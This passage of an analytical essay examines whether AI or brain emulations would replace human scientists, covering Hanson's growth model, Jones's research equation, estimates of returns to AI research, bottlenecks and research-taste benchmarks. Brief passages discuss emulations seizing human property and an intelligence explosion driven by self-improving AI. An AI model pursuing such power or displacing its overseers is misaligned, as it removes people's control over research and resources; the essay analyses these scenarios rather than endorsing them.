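Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the general level of technology, $H$ is human labour, and $U$ is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it. $M$ is ordinary computers and $K$ is all other capital. The exponents are elasticities. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, so $U$ is zero. Once machine workers become worth building, investors add them until an additional one would earn no higher return than an ordinary computer. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

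Writing $g$ for a growth rate and $P$ for the price of computers, steady growth before machine workers is

$$g_Y=\frac{g_A+\alpha g_H-\gamma g_P}{1-\beta-\gamma}$$

and afterwards it is

$$g_Y=\frac{g_A-(\alpha+\gamma)g_P}{1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma}$$

Hanson set $\alpha$ at 0.25, $\beta$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.02, with general technology improving by 1% a year, the human population growing by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halving every two years. Growth then rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Human population growth, $g_H$, does not appear in the second formula. This is displacement in the sense of an elasticity close to zero, although the model covers labour in general, not just research. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, output still doubles every 27 months.

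The model is a less reliable guide to how fast the economy would grow than to whether growth would still depend on human labour. Hanson's 45% estimate assumes that general technology and computer prices improve at the same rates before and after the transition, so it extends two trends that human engineers produced. He made this assumption to keep the estimate conservative. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, moving just 4% of human labour's exponent to machines makes growth keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate.

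### How far human psychology carries over

An emulation starts with the memories and mental habits of the person it copies, and Hanson assumed that brains would remain too poorly understood to allow more than a limited set of tweaks. He therefore applied research on ordinary people to emulations. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives an example. Mental fatigue lowers people's performance by about 0.1% a minute, and rest restores it at about 1% a minute. From this Hanson inferred that emulations would need about a tenth of the working day for breaks, and that many of their tasks would take about an hour. For an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, an hour-long task would take 3.6 seconds of calendar time. The finding about fatigue would still apply, but forecasts of how much work gets done in a calendar year would have to change completely.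 Forecasts of the number of researchers would fail too, because they depend on how long it takes to raise and educate a person.

The main objection is that emulations would not stay like us for long. Hanson himself argued in 1994 that selection alone could change them, without anyone altering a brain. Lenders would look for capable people willing to work for the lowest wages, and the values of those few would soon dominate. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to copies of about a thousand people. Research on average humans would then be the wrong evidence to use.

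The economist Bryan Caplan took this further on Econlib (2016), arguing that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, so most of Hanson's detail would be roughly the opposite of the truth. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan then judged it 80% wrong. Hanson did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, and found that Caplan disagreed with 12 of 19 usable claims. He traced six of the 12 to the assumption that emulations would be robot-like. His best reply was that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. The tally reflects only two economists' opinions, but it shows how much of Hanson's forecast depends on whom employers would copy.

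Editing could change emulations more than selection does. Alexander wrote that researchers could test alterations on thousands of copies of a mind and restore any that went wrong from a backup. Employers might keep emulated workers on a targeted equivalent of stimulants, or control their reward centres, until they wanted to think only about the task. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described a similar process in which the best performers among perhaps millions of copies become the template for the next generation. Shulman thought this would favour groups of copies that were willing to be deleted for the good of their group and might have quite inhuman values.

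In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied to Alexander that human traits exist because they were useful. A wandering mind, for instance, notices hidden problems and opportunities. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that relying on brief copies of a single template would greatly reduce innovation, because copies that had adapted to different tasks might be hard to merge. Both replies are more convincing for research than for routine work, since a scientist who cannot be distracted will miss results the experiment was not designed to find. But Hanson offered no "long term assurances", and the long term could come soon, because he expected the emulation era to last only a year or two by the calendar, which is a thousand years or more for a typical emulation. Even if human psychology described emulations well for centuries of their own experience, an outside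 forecaster could rely on it for only a few months.

### AI trained on human writing

The economics of emulations applies with little change to current AI models, even though they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and have never had a childhood, a body or a career. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) describes its analysis as covering "uploads or AIs", and $U$ in the model can be any machine that does a person's job at a competitive cost.

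Human psychology is a less reliable guide to language models than to brain emulations. An emulation would get tired because it copies the mechanism that makes people tired, whereas a language model can write a convincing account of exhaustion without being exhausted. Findings about the ages at which scientists do their best work, or about what they will give up for their children, don't apply to a language model because it doesn't age or have children.

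Writing passes on results, methods, standards of proof and a sense of which problems matter. A model trained on the complexity theory literature might well identify 3-SAT as important without being told. Writing passes on less of what people rarely put into words, such as how an experimenter can tell that a sample looks wrong. Whether it passes on motives is hardest to judge. Vinge suggested that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one "based on fang and talon", but an AI trained on human writing has learned from many accounts of aggression. Developers also reward models for completing tasks, which may give the models dispositions that no human author had.

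In 1994, Hanson thought it would be particularly hard to see beyond the arrival of human-level AI. AI models now exist, which gives forecasters an advantage they lack with emulations. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times and measure what it does, although the results may not hold for its successor.

### Which features of a successor matter

The claim that AI or posthuman minds would replace human scientists depends mostly on whether people can add capable researchers cheaply and in large numbers. Copying minds makes this possible, and in Hanson's model it is enough to make human labour unimportant, whatever the machines want. Their motives matter more to the direction of research, because minds that care about different things may choose different problems.

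Displaced researchers could still own the laboratories. Hanson expected humans to live comfortably on their investments at the margins of the emulation economy. Caplan answered that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. On that view, humans would remain "ultimately in charge" and could steer research as investors. This arrangement would be less secure because many generations of emulations would pass in a single calendar year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a year would be around 40%.

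The forecasting claim depends on all of these features. Speed and numbers change how much research gets done in a year, while motives determine whether regularities in human behaviour still hold. Hanson's work on investment shows how these effects interact. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) forecast growth on the assumption that future investors would value risk and time much as evolution has taught people to. People discount the future by about 3% a year, which halves the value of a reward delayed by 23 years, roughly a generation. Hanson attributed this to a child carrying only half of a parent's genes. Selection among emulations would remove that reason for impatience, because a copy carries everything. But an emulation that ran a thousand times faster and kept the human habit of discounting would see almost no value in a reward one calendar year away. Depending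 on which effect was stronger, emulations might put far more of their wealth into research than humans do, or almost none.

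## Whether AI researchers could sustain progress without human effort

Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, regardless of who produces the improvements. Evaluating premise 3 requires a model in which progress depends on someone doing the research. Charles Jones provided one in 1995 with an equation linking the growth of technology to the number of people working on it. Much of the recent work on intelligence explosions starts from that equation.

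### Why steady growth takes ever more researchers

In Jones's model, researchers add to technology each year at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology and $L$ is the amount of research labour. (The full version is multiplied by a constant for the productivity of a single researcher.) The exponents represent two obstacles, usually called "stepping on toes" and "fishing out", which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

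The parameter $\lambda$, which Jones took to be at most 1, represents the "stepping on toes" effect, in which researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers increases their output by only 41%. The parameter $\beta$ represents the "fishing out" effect, in which people find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. If $\beta$ were zero, a team of fixed size could improve technology by the same percentage every year forever.

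Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g=\frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If the number of researchers is fixed, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom grows. Progress never stops, but each doubling of technology takes longer than the last. Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps multiplying. Jones suggested that technology had made this possible in the past by supporting a larger population, some of whom did research.

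*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and measured both in a range of industries, products and firms. Research effort had risen substantially, while research productivity had fallen sharply. In the paper's best-known example, Moore's law, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the semiconductor industry has fallen by about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

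### What changes when the researchers are software

A discovery about chips does not create more chip engineers, but a discovery about AI can create more AI researchers. Suppose that $A$ measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and that AI does all the research. A company with a fixed stock of computing power, $C$, can run twice as many AI researchers once its software is twice as efficient. Research labour is then $L = CA$, and the growth rate becomes

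$$g=C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of $A$ now has two effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, and it uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. Growth therefore accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}>1$$

The returns to research, $r$, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). If doubling the effort doubles efficiency, $r$ is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, $r$ is 2. Growth continues at a constant rate if $r$ is exactly 1 and gradually fades if it is lower.

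Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and technology has doubled ten times, making it 1,024 times better than at the start. Ideas are now so much harder to find that growth with a human workforce of fixed size would be 32 times slower than at the start. The AI workforce, however, is also 1,024 times larger. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, it achieves 64 times as much as the original AI workforce would, so growth is twice as fast as at the start. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, it achieves only 16 times as much, and growth is half as fast.

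| Who does the research | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with $\lambda$ = 0.6 ($r$ = 1.2) | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| AI, with $\lambda$ = 0.4 ($r$ = 0.8) | 14 years | 24 months |
| A fixed number of humans, with either value of $\lambda$ | 75 years | 32 years |

In this example, using AI instead of a fixed human workforce makes much more difference than changing $r$ from 0.8 to 1.2. Most discussion of the model, however, concerns whether $r$ is above or below 1. A human workforce could grow, but to keep technology doubling every year, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need about 320,000 after ten years if $\lambda$ were 0.6, and about 5.8 million if it were 0.4.

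When $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the first row of the table technology becomes infinite after about 15 years. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this would really happen. He also shows that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity in a finite time. A value of $r$ above 1 is best understood as a claim that progress would speed up for a while.

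The example also leaves out the sudden growth in the workforce that might occur when research is automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, whereas leading companies currently employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and the estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's.

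With $\lambda$ at 0.4, a thousandfold increase in research labour would make progress about 16 times faster, though neither I nor the model's users would trust that figure. If $r$ were 0.8, progress would then slow down, but it would take about 40 more doublings to return to its original pace.

Jones wrote his equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that it puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that adding enough researchers would produce unlimited progress almost immediately. Progress would still take time even with an infinite number of brilliant researchers, because some discoveries have to come after others.

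### How large the returns to research are

Ho and Whitfill estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared its growth with improvements in software efficiency. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues use, range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. Only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The other two intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

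Chan and colleagues then used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up. Averaged over the three areas, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. The calculation assumes that $r$ stays at this level and that nothing else slows progress.

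An average $\lambda$ of 1.40 is strange because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they discover. Jones included $\lambda$ because researchers get in one another's way. The value matters because the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. If $r$ stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17 when $\lambda$ is 1, and about three years when $\lambda$ is 0.6.

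The data also leave out ideas from other areas, because they count papers in only one. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader measure of effort might raise $r$, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in AI companies. A more serious problem may have made the estimates of $r$ too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind most language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and relatively small ones when it uses little.

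Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not depend on papers. They combined OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from late 2022 onwards into one measure of research effort, giving computing power about two-thirds of the weight. Their growth rates imply an $r$ of about 0.96. They calculate that if computing power stayed fixed while AI labour grew, all their estimates would shrink to a third of their size, which puts every central value below 1. Whether that correction is right depends on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got conflicting answers from two versions of their model.

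The evidence makes acceleration after full automation plausible, but not likely enough to base a forecast on. Ho and Whitfill reached a similar conclusion and called for experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

The value of $r$ matters once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues looked at the present, when people still do much of it, and asked whether AI progress could already keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

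$$\text{returns to research}\times\text{effect of capability on research effort}\times\text{effect of better algorithms on capability}>1$$

All three are elasticities. In the simple model, where AI does everything and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to $A$, the second and third multiply to 1, so the condition is again that $r$ is above 1. As long as research also needs people and computing power, better algorithms raise research effort less than proportionally.

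Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For AI to sustain progress without human effort, each additional point must then raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

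Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which gives an observed rate of about 9% per point, compounded over those 16 points. If productivity had only doubled, the rate would be about 4% per point.

This suggests that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. That is compatible with the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, because AI can make research faster without speeding it up enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

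But the gap is smaller than it looks. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If all the benefit had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, above the 15% threshold. The threshold also depends on the returns to research, and it falls to about 8% with Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of those returns, 1.9.

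### The objection from diminishing returns

Hanson objected to the idea of runaway self-improvement in the 1998 exchange with Vinge. He thought some people imagined an engineer repeatedly trying to make itself 1% smarter, with each round equally hard. Such an engineer would finish each round sooner than the last, and its intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time. In Jones's terms, this assumes $\beta$ is zero.

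Hanson expected the engineer to make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over a century, but the rise had not accelerated. Better computers had made engineers effectively smarter for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design problems had also become harder.

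These examples are good evidence that $\beta$ is above zero, but weaker evidence that it is larger than $\lambda$, because the feedback in them was weak. Better chips gave engineers better design tools, but the industry still had to recruit and train the engineers. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that many technologies have helped to improve themselves, but that AI might do a much larger share of the work of producing its successor.

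The philosopher David Thorstad developed the objection in more detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He granted for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but disputed that self-improvement would then quickly make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His evidence included the number of new drugs that US regulators approved for each billion dollars of research, which fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He also cited farming, where rich countries spent over 60% more on research in 1991 than in 1971 while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

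Thorstad rejected the suggestion that AI researchers might escape this problem, replying that fishing out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He is right, and the model is consistent with this, since $\beta$ is the same whoever does the research. He added that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. But the workforce's growth compounds too. In the example with $\lambda$ at 0.6, the workforce achieves 64 times as much, which more than offsets the 32-fold decline in research productivity.

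Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, even supports the opposite conclusion. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or once every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. The industry therefore got about five doublings of technology for each doubling of effort, which makes $r$ about 5, far above the threshold. The figure for labour alone would be lower, since Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment. Still, the example shows that ideas can become much harder to find in a field where $r$ is well above 1.

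Thorstad's criticism of earlier arguments for an intelligence explosion is harder to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems, citing the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad objected that this was a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Fast growth may not last. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population fitted the data with a curve that reached infinity in 2026.

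The estimates of $r$ are better evidence than one comparison with Turing, but they describe only the past. Ord notes that returns over a limited period cannot show whether growth will keep accelerating, and Chan and colleagues accept that $r$ must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. How much this matters depends on how far one expects progress to go. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times faster once software is about 360 times more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between its release in 2019 and 2026. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require improvement on a scale the field has already seen. Thorstad's doubts apply much more strongly to predictions of an AI that exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice, the sort of claim he set out to criticise.

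He also argued that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. Ord replies that chess ratings are on a logarithmic scale. Measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. Neither scale measures how much more research a better AI can do, which the model needs as an input.

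The simplest version of the model avoids measuring intelligence by letting $A$ stand for the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run. It therefore describes growth in the number of equally able researchers, but not growth in their ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues use the same point to opposite effect, arguing that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, making AI more capable could add more to research than the model allows.

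### Research outside AI

The condition that $r$ must be above 1 applies to AI research because its results increase the supply of researchers, which a better cancer drug does not do. In medicine or materials science, AI labour would grow because of progress in AI research, and the returns to research in each field would determine how much the added labour helped.

On a steady path in Jones's model, technology grows at $r$ times the growth rate of research labour. In a difficult field where $r$ is only 0.2, a human workforce that grows by 4% a year improves technology by less than 1% a year. If AI labour replaces that workforce and doubles every year, technology improves by about 15% a year. Such fast growth in AI labour is plausible. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, and a fully automated workforce would do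 so within months or years at the current rate of efficiency gains.

This assumes that the AI is good at the relevant field. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the wider economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones doing so. They expect rapid progress first in fields where answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. AI research could then speed up dramatically while most of biology continued much as before, with human biologists still doing a good deal of the work.

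### Displacement without acceleration

Full automation of research is not enough for runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as one that assumes it is. In the worked example where $r$ is 0.8, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. Human researchers have no more influence on progress in that case than when $r$ is 1.2.

Progress can also accelerate while people remain necessary, as it seems to have done at Anthropic, so the speed of research is poor evidence of whether humans or AIs drive it. A reader who finds Hanson and Thorstad convincing has good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but can still accept the claim that AI would replace humans as the source of scientific progress.

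Slower progress would not make human researchers important again either. Suppose 5,000 people work alongside AI systems that do the work of 5 million. Hiring 500 more people adds about 0.01% to the total research labour. As long as the software keeps improving, however slowly, the human share keeps shrinking. Whether $r$ was above or below 1, a forecaster who had relied on the number of scientists would have to use computing power and the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ instead.

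That result assumes that AI researchers can fully substitute for human ones. Adding the 5,000 people to the 5 million AI researchers makes this assumption, and so does setting $L$ equal to $CA$, which leaves people out of the equation. If some part of research needed a person, 5 million AI researchers might get no more done than the 5,000 people could keep up with. Jones's model can show whether AI researchers would sustain progress if they could do the whole job, but not whether they could do it.

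## What could keep human researchers necessary

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and each step has to wait for the one before. AI does 90 days' worth of the work 20 times faster, while the other ten days stay at human speed. The AI's part now takes 4.5 days, so the project takes 14.5 days and runs 6.9 times faster. Further gains in AI speed help less and less, because even if the AI's part took no time, the ten human days would remain and the project could never run more than ten times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors cannot speed up the parts of a program that must run in sequence.

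The ten days of human work are a bottleneck, meaning that no other input can replace them and a shortage of them limits the whole project. Because everything else got faster, human speed now affects the project's pace almost seven times as much as it used to. If the people worked 1% faster, the project would speed up by 0.7%, compared with 0.1% before the AI arrived.

The benefit of removing the human step has grown too. Removing those ten days would once have made the project 11% faster, but now it would make it more than three times as fast. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a professor who expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means".

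### How far one input can replace another

Real projects are often more flexible than this one. A team that is short of equipment can plan its experiments more carefully, and a team that is short of people can run more experiments and think less about each. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function:

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

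Here $F$ is the effective amount of research effort, $K$ and $L$ are two inputs, such as computing power and researchers, and $\gamma$ is the weight on $K$. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and effort can grow without limit even if one of them stays fixed. If $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed input sets a ceiling on effort. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, which also has no ceiling. Hanson used this form for his economy of machine workers.

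The 100-day project corresponds to $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, where $K$ is the AI's speed, 20, and $L$ is the people's speed, 1. Both exponents are then −1, so the formula gives $1/(0.9/20+0.1/1)$, or about 6.9.

The value of $\sigma$ matters enormously when one input grows a lot. The table shows how research effort changes when one of two equally weighted inputs increases a thousandfold.

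| $\sigma$ | Research effort is multiplied by | Ceiling if the input keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 266 | none |

Two economists could therefore agree that AI will soon supply a thousand times as much research labour, but their estimates of the resulting research could still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Limits that slow machines as well

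The formula applies to any scarce input. If the ten human days were replaced by a bacterial culture that takes ten days to grow, the project still could not run more than ten times faster. But a laboratory with no people would have to wait just as long for the culture. Shortages of chips, data or time slow down research whoever does it. Human researchers stay necessary only if there is some task that only people can do or that a rule reserves for them.

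Writers on bottlenecks often list both kinds of limit together, which makes the case that human researchers will remain necessary look stronger than it is.

| Proposed limit | Does it keep human researchers necessary? |
|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | No |
| Data | Only where the data must come from human experts |
| Long training runs | No |
| Physical experiments | Only while machines cannot handle the apparatus |
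| Trials of new drugs | No, since they need human patients, not human researchers |
| Judgement about what to try | As long as people judge better than AI |
| Approval by a company or regulator | As long as the rule lasts, though the approver need not be a researcher |

Chan and colleagues discuss several of these limits, along with the diminishing returns that make later ideas harder to find for everyone. One limit, data, depends less on people than it used to. Language models learned mainly from internet text and demonstrations by human experts. After 2028, the supply of text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, though, models now learn from whether their own attempts at a problem succeed. Biology has fewer quick and reliable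 checks, so progress there may have to wait for real-world results.

Training runs can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by training more efficiently, or avoid some of it by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either approach could reduce the wait. If neither reduced it much, AI progress might come in quarterly steps, with AI researchers waiting between them.

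Computing power has received the most study. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute it for labour, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing per employee, they can presumably use one in place of the other. This method gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, well into the range where inputs are substitutes.

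But the largest models also grew much larger, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages even as chips became cheaper. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would achieve nothing.

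If $\sigma$ is above 1, software improvements alone could plausibly produce an intelligence explosion. If it is below 1, they could do so only if progress would also have exploded with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their data cannot settle which version is right. They had no figures for how much computing most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, even though they wanted to measure the effect of changing it. Chan and colleagues also point out that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve those predictions.

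Whatever its result, the measurement is weak evidence about whether people would still be needed. Whitfill and Wu start by assuming an AI that substitutes perfectly for human researchers, so they add the number of AI researchers to the number of human ones. If a lack of computing power then limits progress, an additional researcher of either kind contributes very little. A severe chip shortage would therefore make human researchers less important to the pace of science.

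Keeping some human researchers would free a little computing power, because AI researchers run on chips that a company could otherwise use for experiments. It probably wouldn't free enough to justify the humans' pay. A former research scientist at a leading AI company suggested to Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

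*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the kind of limit that could keep people in research. In its model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another, and AI can do only some of them. Better technology increases the amount of research that AI can do with each chip and, separately, reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

The 100-day project shows why AI's efficiency should be considered separately from the range of work it can do. If people do 10% of the work, greater efficiency can never make the project more than ten times faster. If AI becomes able to do nine-tenths of that remaining work, people do only 1%, and the limit rises to 100 times. An AI company that only made its existing models cheaper to run would soon get close to the tenfold limit and could not pass it.

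As long as some research tasks still require humans, people can have a great deal of influence while doing very little of the work. If AI did 99% of a laboratory's tasks almost instantly and the staff spent all their time on the last 1%, the laboratory could produce nearly 100 times as many results as the same staff could without AI. Human researchers would still determine its pace, so the displacement claim would be false. Their influence could stay high until AI learned to do the last task and then fall almost to nothing.

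How soon that happens depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. Davidson and colleagues (2026) modelled a related question, assuming that progress in one technology helps research in another and that a growing economy pays for more of both. Chan and colleagues summarise the result as showing that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks were slow to automate. They add that there are no data on which tasks are likely to stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

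AI still cannot do some research tasks that people can. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models leading Epoch AI's general index of AI capability fell short when Epoch tested them on its own work. But present failures are a poor guide to permanent ones, so anyone arguing that people will stay necessary needs to identify a task that AI is both bad at now and slow to improve at.

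### Research judgement

The most common suggestion is "research taste", the ability to tell which problems and methods are worth trying. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and found this idea among both optimists and sceptics. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to separate the good ones from the bad. Participants also raised computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

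One participant, a PhD student, expected this to last because a small number of research ideas have most of the impact, and even experts with decades of experience have trouble recognising them in advance. The student argued that machine learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data, while recognising these ideas requires spotting exceptions. A scientist at a leading AI company disagreed, saying that human time would no longer be a constraint once models could reliably rank their own answers. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff know more about their latest models, but they also have more reason to believe in them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and they spoke before most of the systems now in use existed.

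Several groups have since tried to measure research judgement directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other. The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Human researchers would do so an estimated 77% of the time, based on scores from colleagues who had not joined the same discussion.

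Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some of their mistakes seem fairly superficial. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the affected pairs, though there were only 18.

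Baig and colleagues noted that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. This weakens the case that judgement will improve automatically with general ability. With only 92 pairs, however, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models may be noise.

The human figure is also hard to interpret. Before discussion and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They reached 77% on pairs chosen because the difference seemed clear. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had done little written reasoning and had no web search. More fundamentally, the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried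 out the proposals to see which worked, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could score badly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids that problem by running the experiments. A person or a model decided what to try on each of eight problems in AI research, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. The paper defines taste as efficiency, so a researcher who reaches the same result with half the computing time has twice the taste. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each problem, and models were compared with the best human attempt on each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did. The best models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

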